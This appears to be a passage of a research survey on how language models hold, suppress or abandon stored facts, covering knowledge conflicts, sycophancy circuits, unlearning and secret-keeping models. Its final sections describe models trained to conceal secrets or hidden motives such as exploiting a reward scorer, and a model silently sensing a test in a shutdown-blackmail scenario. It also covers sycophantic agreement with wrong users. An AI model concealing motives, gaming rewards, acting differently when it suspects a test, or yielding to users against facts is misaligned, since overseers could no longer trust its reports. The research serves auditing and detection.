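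The signal may partly represent visible obstacles. A simple classifier of Qwen's hidden states recognised 89% of cases where an object disappeared behind a wall, but only 34% of cases at a tunnel exit, 8% with a seesaw and 7% with dice. Directions computed from videos that hid the outcome also transferred much better than directions computed from videos that stopped early.

The researchers examined about 100 answers made up by the version of Qwen3-VL that thinks before answering. In 24% of them, the written reasoning contained doubt that the final answer left out. When the question referred to something absent from the seesaw, dice and similar videos, this version abstained 72% of the time, compared with 82% for the version without thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, abstained more often with thinking.

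### Hedging that follows literary convention

A model without chat training shows what happens when nothing teaches it to connect ignorance with words such as "I don't know". In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model only on classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century. They measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability.

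Average perplexity was 31 on 92 prompts about real historical events and 75, or 2.39 times as high, on 92 prompts about invented ones. It was highest, at 133, when a prompt added a fictional detail to a real event. For example, one prompt combined the fact that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination with the invented claim that he presented the art of flying.

The model expressed doubt, with phrases such as "not known" or "never heard of", in 8.3% of its replies to familiar questions but only 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones, such as what the internet is. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in classical texts, where an official may say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. In their account, the model learned to use such phrases in reply to the kinds of questions they usually follow in those texts, so unfamiliar questions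 don't prompt them.

The difference in hedging is only suggestive, because it comes from seven stages of a single training run. Chen and colleagues' broader comparison is more convincing. They also tested four English and three Japanese models without chat training, and none of the eight models hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions, although six had higher perplexity on invented history.

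High perplexity is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the paper's title suggests. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of the prompt are, and "the art of flying" would be improbable after almost any examination. The researchers also measured perplexity and hedging on different sets of prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model detected its ignorance on the questions where it failed to hedge, though it does show that a model can learn to express uncertainty without learning when to do so.

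### Training that rewards guessing

If later training has to make this connection, it can also weaken it. Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer, loses *t* points for a wrong one and gets zero for abstaining. If its answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *t*(1 − *p*)

The expected score from answering is above zero when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *t*/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the penalty for an error. With no penalty, even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with three points, more than 75%. Nguyen and colleagues blame training and tests that reward guessing for part of the problem, citing a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Kalai and colleagues. Changing the penalty moves the cutoff but doesn't by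 itself improve the model's estimate of *p*.

Pramono and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-VL ignores its written doubts because its training rewarded fluent, committed reasoning without penalising speculation. The evidence from hidden states and replies is consistent with this explanation but indirect, and they did not test it by changing the rewards.

A comparison between models gives somewhat better evidence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 describe no similar training. Both models answered 30 to 32% of all questions correctly, so Llama's many refusals don't seem to have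 lowered its accuracy much on this test.

But the two models differ in much more than this stage of training. Nearly every question about recent events named a year, and a classifier could identify these questions from their text alone with about 95% accuracy. Llama could have reached its high refusal rate by learning to decline questions that mention recent years, without estimating what its weights contain.

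## Known facts outweighed by the prompt or the user

A model that has stored a fact may still answer wrongly because the prompt contains a different answer. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B a set of trivia questions. It answered 71% correctly when it saw only the question, but 36% when the prompt also contained a passage in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The model therefore answered at least a third of the questions correctly without the passage but wrongly with it.

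In this kind of loss, the model retrieves the fact, but the signal from a false statement in the prompt has more influence on its answer. The model still has the fact and states it again once the false statement is removed. But following the prompt is sometimes right. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina's men's football team, who were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match should accept a prompt that reports the result. A change of answer is therefore a loss only if the statement is false and the model had no good reason to trust it.

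Researchers can check whether a model knows the answer by asking the same question without the false statement. When Fouilhé and colleagues did this for 31 models, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and all the GPT-2 models named none of the book authors correctly. When these models repeated a false author from the prompt, it therefore showed only that they had never learned the right one. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, so on those questions the stored answer competed with the prompt.

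### A false capital in the prompt

The idea that particular attention heads decide this competition comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. Their prompts state a false capital and then ask for the real one, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Some heads add information that favours "Warsaw", and others copy "London" from the prompt. An invented example of direct logit attribution shows how they compete:

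| Component | Logit, Warsaw | Logit, London | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory head | +3.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Copying head | +0.5 | +5.0 | −4.5 |
| Suppressing head | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Everything else | +6.0 | +5.5 | +0.5 |
| **Total** | **9.5** | **10.0** | **−0.5** |

The model answers "London" even though the memory head has promoted "Warsaw". Without the false statement, the copying and suppressing heads would have nothing to act on, and "Warsaw" would lead by 3.

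Yu and colleagues looked for such heads among the 384 in Pythia-1.4b, using 100 prompts on which the model gave the memorised capital and 100 on which it gave the false capital stated in the prompt. They then multiplied the output of a single memory head in layer 15 by −0.7 and tested the model on all 62,992 pairings of a country with a false capital. The model repeated the false capital 86% of the time, up from 26%, and gave the memorised one 4% of the time, down from 43%.

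A negative factor reverses the head's contribution, which is a stronger change than removing it with a factor of zero. In the table, the memory head's +2.5 would become −1.75, so the head would push towards "London". The opposite change, amplifying the memory head, was much less effective and raised the share of memorised answers only to about 50%.

The head seems to deal with geography rather than truth in general. The directions it writes most strongly in correspond largely to geographical words. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on a dataset that covers other subjects, the model gave fewer right answers, fewer copied answers, and more answers that were neither.

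### Suppressing the copied word

A head can also make the model more likely to state a stored fact without retrieving it, as the suppressing head in the table does. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found two such heads in GPT-2 small. On 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model repeated the false answer 96% of the time. The two heads accounted for about 70% of the total contribution from heads that favoured the true answer over the false one. Both attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit, but barely raised that of "Apple".

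Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

The word "Redefine" makes these prompts ambiguous, since a user who redefines something may want the model to go along with it. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with other opening words. Without any change to the model's heads, the choice made little difference, with 3% true answers for "Fact Check" and 6% for "Validate". But when they kept "Redefine" and replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer 50% of the time, again with its heads unchanged. Much of the original effect therefore came from the model's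 tendency to complete a repeated sentence the same way.

Dotsinski and colleagues found two other problems. GPT-2 small put the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts even without the false statement, so it didn't know many of the supposedly outweighed facts. The main findings held when the researchers removed those facts. The dataset also contains many products whose names include the maker, such as Microsoft Office 2007. Amplifying the two heads made true answers the majority in only three categories: cars, computers, and internet and telecoms.

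### Pruning heads on either side

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, made the clearest case for two opposed groups of attention heads, which they call memory heads and context heads. They kept only questions that a model could answer correctly by itself, then added a statement naming a false capital. To measure one head's importance, they replaced its output with the output it produced when a placeholder stood in for the false capital. They held all the other heads at their original values, so the change in the logits came only from the chosen head.

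They then pruned selected heads by setting their outputs to zero. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, pruning context heads raised the share of memorised answers from an average of 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning memory heads raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads selected using capitals also worked for official languages, countries and continents, though usually less well. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the share of memorised answers rose from 59% to 98% for capitals, but only from 42% to 53% for continents.

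The pruning result is good evidence that the false statement does not erase the fact. Pruning adds no information about Warsaw, so the right answer must come from what the model already holds. However, a model that can't copy from the prompt is in much the same position as one that never received the false statement. The result therefore shows only that the model could retrieve the fact. To show that it retrieved the fact in the unedited run, we need the memory heads' contributions in that run.

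### Heads whose role depends on the prompt

Later work supports the idea that the two kinds of head compete, but not that the division between them is fixed. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared prompts that contain one false sentence with prompts that support the false answer with a fluent passage. In Gemma-2b, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital after a single sentence. For two of these heads, removal lowered that probability after a passage. Removing one of the two raised the probability by 13 percentage points after a single sentence and lowered it by 17 after a passage.

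The effects of switching off several heads also don't simply add up. With a supporting passage, the right capital had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, so a removal that helps on its own may not help after other heads are removed.

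In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Disabling it, or amplifying the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers from 15% to just 22%. Their method for finding heads depends on the logit lens, so it may have missed some that matter.

Details unrelated to the evidence also affect whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. In experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, larger models usually gave more memorised answers, but Qwen3-14B's share of memorised answers differed by up to 95 percentage points depending on whether the prompt ended with a question or with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital 29% of the time, which rose to 93% when a paragraph about plant cells separated the false statement from the question. The same kind of filler made many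 Qwen3 and Ministral models less likely to give the false capital.

Post-training also had no consistent effect. It raised the share of memorised answers by 21 percentage points in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 13 in Qwen3. A memory head is therefore best understood as a head that makes the stored answer more likely on a given kind of prompt.

### Example labels that override the answer

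A prompt can outweigh what a model knows without stating anything false about the question. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave models eight worked examples followed by a new item. In one task, each example was a short description labeled "dog" or "cat", such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". When all eight examples were labeled "cat" and the new item described a dog, accuracy was 12% or lower in all six models tested (0.8 to 8 billion parameters), compared with 51 to 86% with balanced labels.

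Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B and found that in layers 9 to 11, "dog" scored higher than "cat" on nearly 100% of the dog descriptions, even when the answer in every example was "cat". By layer 14 the figure was 0%. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer in its middle layers and overrides it in its upper layers.

Uniform labels explain only part of the drop, because accuracy in the upper layers fell with balanced labels too, from about 100% to 49%. The accuracy figures also count only descriptions of dogs, so the middle layers would reach 100% even if they gave "dog" a slightly higher score whatever the description. Liu argues that the balanced prompts control for bias in the lens, but a constant preference for "dog" would affect both kinds of prompt equally. Showing that the same layers favour "cat" on descriptions of cats would rule out such a preference.

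Activation patching provides evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. For each item, Liu ran Pythia-1B on a matching prompt with balanced labels and copied the attention outputs from three layers into the run with uniform labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 on the balanced prompt. By Liu's calculation, this recovers 98.4% of the gap (95% interval 84 to 112%), while the average over all 560 possible sets of three layers was 18%. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching five layers recovered 89%.

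The patch shows that the labels act through these attention layers. It doesn't show that the right answer was already present in the run with uniform labels, because the copied outputs come from a run that favours the right answer more strongly. In Pythia, copying four of the 128 heads recovered 88% of the gap. Yet switching off the heads that most strongly promoted "cat" didn't bring "dog" back, apparently because other heads carry the same signal, and it made the model worse on balanced prompts.

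Eight identical labels could also be evidence that the task is to say "cat" every time. Liu tested this by giving the examples a mix of five meaningless labels, such as "foo" and "vex", which don't point to any sensible task. The models still gave the right word a probability below 0.2% and put 42 to 67% on the five labels. But a model could reasonably infer that the answer must be one of the five labels, so the result doesn't rule out inference about the task.

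The effect of example order is harder to explain as inference about the task. One correctly labelled dog among seven "cat" examples raised accuracy from 0 to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first. The evidence about the task is the same in both cases, so the difference suggests that the model gives much more weight to recent labels.

### Agreement with a user's wrong opinion

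A user's opinion can outweigh a fact the model knows, much as a false statement in a passage can. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, measured it with multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question, always naming a wrong option. Seven models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 47 to 95%. These figures include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway.

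Whether models agreed with an opinion depended more on its wording than on the user's stated expertise. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed each model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. Models agreed more when the opinion was in the first person ("I believe") than in the third ("they believe"), by an average of 13.6%.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the answer through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. When the user gave no opinion, a preference for the right option developed between about layers 16 and 19. When the user gave an opinion, the preference shifted towards the user's option over the same layers, and the right option never gained a strong lead. This differs from Liu's result with example labels, where the right answer appeared and then vanished. The measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that the opinion keeps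 the right answer from taking the lead, although they describe the effect as an override of learned knowledge.

They also patched hidden states in both directions. Copying a state from a run without an opinion lowered Llama's agreement by 36%, and copying one from a run with an opinion raised it to 47% on neutral prompts. However, they patched layer 32, Llama's last. The output depends directly on that layer, so the copied state is bound to contain much of the answer, and the result reveals little about how the opinion took effect.

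### Early heads that carry the opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated the user's opinion from the answer it produces. They used only questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly after a user named a wrong option. They then compared three prompts:

| Prompt | What changes | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|
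| Plain | Nothing | (D) Helium |
| With an opinion | The user says "I believe the answer is (B)" | (B) Hydrogen |
| With swapped labels | Helium is now option B | (B) Helium |

The model writes the same letter in response to the second and third prompts, but only the second involves an opinion. At each layer, Chen and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state from the plain run into each of the other two runs and measured how far the logits moved back towards D. In Llama 3.1 8B, the copy began to have an effect around layer 12 in the run with an opinion, but had almost none before layer 17 in the run with swapped labels. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model selects an answer.

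The same method applied to single heads found two groups. Late heads, from layer 17 on, mattered in both comparisons, and probes could read from them the answer the model was about to give. Some earlier heads mattered only when the user gave an opinion. Probes could read the user's option from these opinion heads, but not the right answer. Switching off a small number of opinion heads removed most of the agreement with the user and barely reduced accuracy on plain prompts. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

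Opinion heads do more than copy a letter. Chen and colleagues replaced "(B)" with a description that shares no words with the option, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same. The overlap was also eight out of ten for questions without options and for conversations in which the user disputed a correct answer and proposed another.

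In these results, the user's opinion arrives first and redirects the late heads, which then retrieve the user's option instead of the right one. This revises the account in which two answers compete at the end. The right answer may still be available elsewhere in the network. It certainly is when the model answers correctly before the user objects, because the objection can't change the hidden states that produced that answer, and the model can still attend to them.

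### Doubt without an alternative answer

A user can also change a model's answer without proposing a different one. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user named an option. After the objection, probes could decode the original, correct answer from several of the other six. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the correct answer so that another can replace it.

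If so, they resemble the suppressing heads of Ortu and colleagues but act on the right answer instead of the wrong one. The probes don't show whether these heads raise or lower that answer's logit, but direct logit attribution could. Switching off the opinion heads might leave this form of agreement mostly intact.

### Updating on testimony or overriding a fact

All these studies treat the stored answer as what the model knows and the prompt as an interference. But people learn many facts from others, and a model that changes its answer may be treating the user's statement as evidence. Suppose a model gives option D a probability of 70% and option B 10%, so the odds favour D by 7 to 1. A user then says the answer is B. If users name the right option with probability *r* and otherwise pick one of the three wrong options at random, the statement multiplies the odds in favour of B by

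*r* / ((1 − *r*)/3) = 3*r* / (1 − *r*)

For a user who is right 60% of the time, this factor is 4.5, so the model should keep D. For a user who is right 80% of the time, it is 12, so the model should switch to B. The two options are equally likely at 70%. Agreeing with the user is therefore a reasoning error only if the model gives the user's statement more weight than the user's reliability justifies.

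Yu and colleagues found that models kept the memorised capital more often for countries that appear frequently in the training text. That fits this account, since a well-informed person also resists a false claim more firmly. But the same pattern would appear if a familiar fact simply produced a larger logit, so the finding doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Other results are harder to reconcile with updating. The factor above depends on the source's reliability, yet claimed expertise had almost no effect in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. A paragraph about plant cells changed many answers about capitals, though it contained no evidence about them. Neither result rules out updating. Some of the expert descriptions were awkward ("As an Authority in Computational Linguistics"), and a model may have learned that such claims are weak evidence. A model could also update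 on testimony but do it badly.

Patching and pruning can't show whether a model has sincerely accepted the user's claim. Even if it had, removing the heads that carry the claim would restore its original answer, just as a person who had never heard the claim would keep their old belief. Testing for sincere acceptance requires leaving the claim in place and checking whether the model treats it as true for other purposes.

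Researchers could do this with the false statement about Poland. They would first confirm that the model knows the capital and can answer the follow-up question below without the statement. The two explanations then predict different results:

| Test after the user says the capital is London | Updating | Overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Vary whether the user was right on nine of ten earlier questions or only one | The accurate user changes the answer much more often | Both change it about equally often |
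| Have a different person ask which river runs through Poland's capital | The Thames | The Vistula |
| Rank the two cities with a probe trained on conversations without opinions | London first | Warsaw first |

The river question is useful because the prompt mentions neither river for the model to copy, and the new speaker has expressed no opinion for it to agree with. The probe would need a control for whether it merely detects the mention of London in the prompt. The results could also be mixed if the model updates on statements from reliable sources but gives in to unreliable ones. None of these studies ran all three tests on the same facts, so they show more clearly how a prompt or a user changes the answer than whether the model still represents the original answer as true.

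## Knowledge a model has been trained not to state

Further training can stop a model from stating a fact in any conversation, whereas a false statement in a prompt affects only one. Developers train models to decline some questions, and they use a procedure called unlearning that is meant to make a model forget private or dangerous information. Both kinds of training stop the model from giving the answer, but they may either remove the fact from the weights or leave it there and change only whether the model states it.

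### How to tell removal from suppression

Suppose a developer trains a model to stop naming the author of a certain novel. The training may have removed the fact or only suppressed it. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use a demanding standard for removal, which is that the model should be indistinguishable from one trained without the fact. In suppression, the weights still hold the fact, but the model no longer uses it to answer. Three kinds of evidence help to distinguish removal from suppression.

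| Evidence | After removal | After suppression | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model can't name the author in any context | It fails on direct questions but may succeed in other contexts | Nobody can test every context |
| Hidden states | A probe does no better than on a model that never learned the fact | A probe can pick out the author | The probe may rely on general cues, such as the novel's language |
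| Weights | The parameters that supported the fact have changed | They are mostly the same | Unchanged parameters may no longer affect any answer |

Testing a model's behaviour can show that training failed to remove a fact, but it can't prove that the fact is gone. To show that the fact is suppressed, researchers have to find it in the hidden states or the weights and show that it could still affect an answer. Training can also weaken a model's knowledge of a fact without removing it, an intermediate case that the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats as a separate level.

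### Traces that unlearning leaves in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined the weights directly. They identified vectors associated with particular concepts, among those that MLP layers add to the residual stream, and checked how unlearning affected them. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly stopped the model from using them. Deleting the vectors did remove the associated knowledge, so that knowledge depended on them.

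A model could stop stating a fact that it still holds if training strengthens neurons that oppose the answer. An invented example shows why the output can't reveal the difference:

| | Support for "basketball" | Opposition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +6 | −1 | +5 |
| After removal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| After suppression | +6 | −6 | 0 |

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of an answer. They multiplied the neuron's activation by the gradient of that probability, which describes how the probability responds to a small change in the neuron. They used several methods to make a Llama model with 3 billion parameters unlearn facts about celebrities. With most methods, the neurons' influence against the answer grew more than their influence in favor of it shrank. But gradients describe only small changes,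 so switching off the opposing neurons would be a more direct test of their effect.

Lee and colleagues measure how much of a fact is left by comparing three versions of a model. The full model learned the fact, the retain model never saw it, and the unlearned model learned it and then went through unlearning. They copy hidden states from the retain model into the full model, one layer at a time, at the positions that predict the answer. This lowers the log-probability of the answer by an amount Δ_retain. Copying from the unlearned model instead lowers it by Δ_unlearned. As long as Δ_unlearned lies between zero and Δ_retain at each layer, the score for a fact is

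depth = Σ Δ_unlearned / Σ Δ_retain

The sums cover only layers where Δ_retain is above 0.05. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means the hidden states are no more useful than those of a model that never learned it. Suppose the drops at three layers are 1, 2 and 3 for the retain model, and 0.1, 0.4 and 2.5 for the unlearned model. The score is 3/6, or 0.5, but most of the loss is at the last layer. The first two layers still hold most of the information, as we would expect from suppression.

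On facts about invented authors, this score separated 30 models that had learned the facts from 30 that hadn't, with an AUC of 0.97. A measure of the overall similarity between hidden states reached only 0.65. This weaker result is a reason for caution about *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), which found that unlearning hardly changed the hidden states in the first two-thirds of the layers. A single fact may be such a small part of a hidden state that the similarity would stay high even if the fact were gone. A drawback of the depth score is that it requires a retain model, which for a large commercial system would mean training a second model without the fact.

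### Cultural knowledge behind a refusal

Safety training may also suppress knowledge that nobody intended to remove. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026, earlier titled *The Alignment Veto*), Zahraei, Tur and colleagues compared 26 models' answers to 864 survey questions with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The questions came from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. The researchers classed 29 of them as sensitive because safety training often targets their topics, which include LGBTQ+ acceptance, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

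Each question came in three versions. One mentioned no country, one told the model to imagine being from a particular country, such as Iraq, and one asked how an average person from that country would respond. Each version appeared in English and in the country's own language, making six framings. Only the third version clearly asks for a fact, so a model that won't play the part of an Iraqi isn't necessarily withholding what it knows about Iraq.

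They scored a model's prediction by its distance from the survey average:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option)

When a model declined to answer, the researchers took the logits of the valid options at the first token of its reply, converted them to probabilities and calculated the average option number, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if options 1 to 4 have probabilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40%, the average is 3.0. If the survey average is 3.3, the accuracy is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9.

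On the sensitive questions, this internal estimate averaged 0.718 accuracy when the models declined to answer, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave. The internal estimate was more accurate in 19 of the 23 models with alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that these models often form an accurate estimate and then block it, which they call the alignment veto. This differs from the default "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which responds to unfamiliar names rather than sensitive topics.

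The difference of 0.028 is small, and it comes from comparing questions that models declined with different questions that they answered. It also compares an average over several options with a stated answer, and an average is less likely to be extreme. Zahraei and colleagues argue that a measurement bias should affect less sensitive questions too, where they found no significant gap. However, the gap in average accuracy also disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. The estimate for a single question can change when the options are relabeled, so Zahraei and colleagues use such estimates only to describe large groups of questions.

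In behavioural tests, asking about an average person reduced refusals and improved accuracy on the sensitive questions. Base models, which rarely refuse, gained almost nothing from this framing, so the improvement probably didn't come just from a clearer question. Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered accuracy by 0.05 on average.

Suppression explains only some of the errors. For 11 of the 29 sensitive questions, the models often declined but were fairly accurate when they answered. For another nine, mostly about gender equality, they answered readily but poorly. The models' information on those nine was inaccurate, so removing the refusals wouldn't help.

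### From early encoding to late inversion

Zahraei and colleagues followed the cultural information through the layers by training probes to predict how each country's survey average differed from the average across countries for the same question. The probes' R², the share of the variation they explain, was between 0.06 and 0.14 in layers 2 and 3 and below zero in layers 28 to 32. They interpret this as a late inversion, in which alignment training counteracts the cultural information that the early layers encode, and they report that the logit lens supports this account.

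A negative R² means only that the probe's predictions are worse than a constant guess, which can happen when the probe overfits its training data. The early result may arise because hidden states in layers 2 and 3 contain little more than the country's name, from which a probe could learn which countries tend to score high. Zahraei and colleagues ran the probes and the logit lens only on models that had undergone alignment training. They had no base models for comparison, so they describe the link between that training and the late inversion as suggestive.

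They also trained sparse autoencoders on layer 17 of Tulu-3-8B, an open model with checkpoints from several stages of training. One latent was active on 28.6% of the sensitive prompts, fewer than 0.4% of the moderately sensitive ones and none of the harmless ones. They repeated the analysis with 30 separately trained autoencoders. Setting the selected latent to zero raised the model's predicted answer on sensitive questions by an average of 0.29, though the change was positive for only 16 of the 30 autoencoders. The higher predictions were not necessarily more accurate. Setting the latent to zero never changed the answers to harmless questions, as expected if it is inactive on them.

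The effect was already present after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Zahraei and colleagues therefore suggest that the gate appears at this stage. They call the latent a candidate, because they measured its effect through the logit lens rather than in the model's replies, and they found no comparable latent in OLMo or Llama.

Patching provides more direct evidence about replies. Researchers paired prompts that asked the same question about two countries, where the model answered for one country and declined for the other. Copying hidden states from the answered prompt into the declined one changed the model's decision in 42 of 48 pairs. Copying in the opposite direction changed it in 7 of 48. This shows that hidden states can control whether the model answers, though the test covered only eight questions in one model. It doesn't show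 that safety training created the difference between the countries.

### Models trained to keep a known secret

Researchers usually can't be sure what a model has learned to withhold. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing the secrets themselves. They trained three types of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it.

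| Type | Original model | Secret | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word without writing it |
| User Gender | Gemma 2 9B | Whether the user is male or female | Adapts its advice |
| Secret Side Constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | An encoded instruction in the prompt | Follows the instruction without revealing it |

The training data for the first two types never stated the secret, so the models had to infer it. In tests that required the secret, all three types did about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt. This shows that the models had the knowledge, which researchers usually have to infer from probes.

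A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. In the baseline condition, it saw only a prompt and the reply. In the other conditions, it also received information from the secret-keeping model's hidden states, such as the most probable tokens according to the logit lens or a list of sparse autoencoder latents. The researchers ranked the latents by

score = average activation × log(1/*d*)

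where *d* is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the latent is active. This favours rare latents, which are more informative. One that is active on a single token in 10,000 gets a weight of 9.2, compared with 0.7 for one that is active on half of all tokens.

On ordinary prompts, information from the hidden states significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same kind of information from the original model, before it learned the secret, gave no improvement or made the guesses worse. The only exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control rules out that the auditor benefited merely from having more text. Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of latents, probably because each secret was a specific word or instruction.

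When the prompt asked about the secret directly, reading the hidden states still helped reveal the user's gender and the encoded instruction, but hardly helped reveal the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so the secret may never appear in the hidden states. Failing to find a fact there doesn't show that the weights no longer hold it. Overall, methods that used only the models' text were more effective than those that read hidden states.

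The training method can also make secrets too easy to find. The researchers first trained the Taboo and User Gender models only on examples related to their secrets, which left signs of them in hidden states even where the secrets were irrelevant. They corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations. Each model still learned its secret in a single round of training, and a model that learned one gradually might represent it less clearly.

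### Descriptions of hidden states in ordinary language

The logit lens gives the auditor single tokens, and a probe can answer only the question it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that describes a hidden state in a few short passages of English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives a hidden state *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z*. The second, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training reduces the average value of

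loss = ‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²

Both copies first learn from another Claude model's summaries of text. The reconstructor then learns to match the hidden states more closely, while training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make close matches possible. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries. In the three Claude models studied, the method reconstructed 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in hidden states, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average hidden state and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

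The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The descriptions often contain false details about the text, although their general themes are more reliable. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

### Beliefs that a model does not voice

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. In one safety test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, but chose not to. In one transcript, the model never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its hidden states included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

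To measure how often this happens, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned suspecting a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations.

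The rule about 50 tokens makes these percentages hard to interpret. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such mistakes are rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. The rule can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own words did, apparently because the sampled tokens seldom included the short passage where the model said it suspected a test.

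A model stores a fact such as Jordan's sport in its weights, but it has to form a belief about being tested from the prompt, so the belief can be false and can change between conversations. Researchers can look up the right answer to a factual question. They also know whether a conversation is a test, but not whether the model believes it is. A model may also leave the belief unmentioned because it has no reason to mention it, not because it is suppressing it.

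Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no direct record of whether the model believed it was being tested, so they checked whether their measure of this awareness changed when the belief should. Measured awareness was higher in tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a hidden state that only represented the artificial style of a prompt would respond in the same way. The experiments give stronger support to the claim that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use than to the claim that it believes it is being tested.

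Anthropic also applied the method to a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its replies and to conceal this motive. Without access to the training data, automated auditors identified the motive 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

### Whose knowledge a description contains

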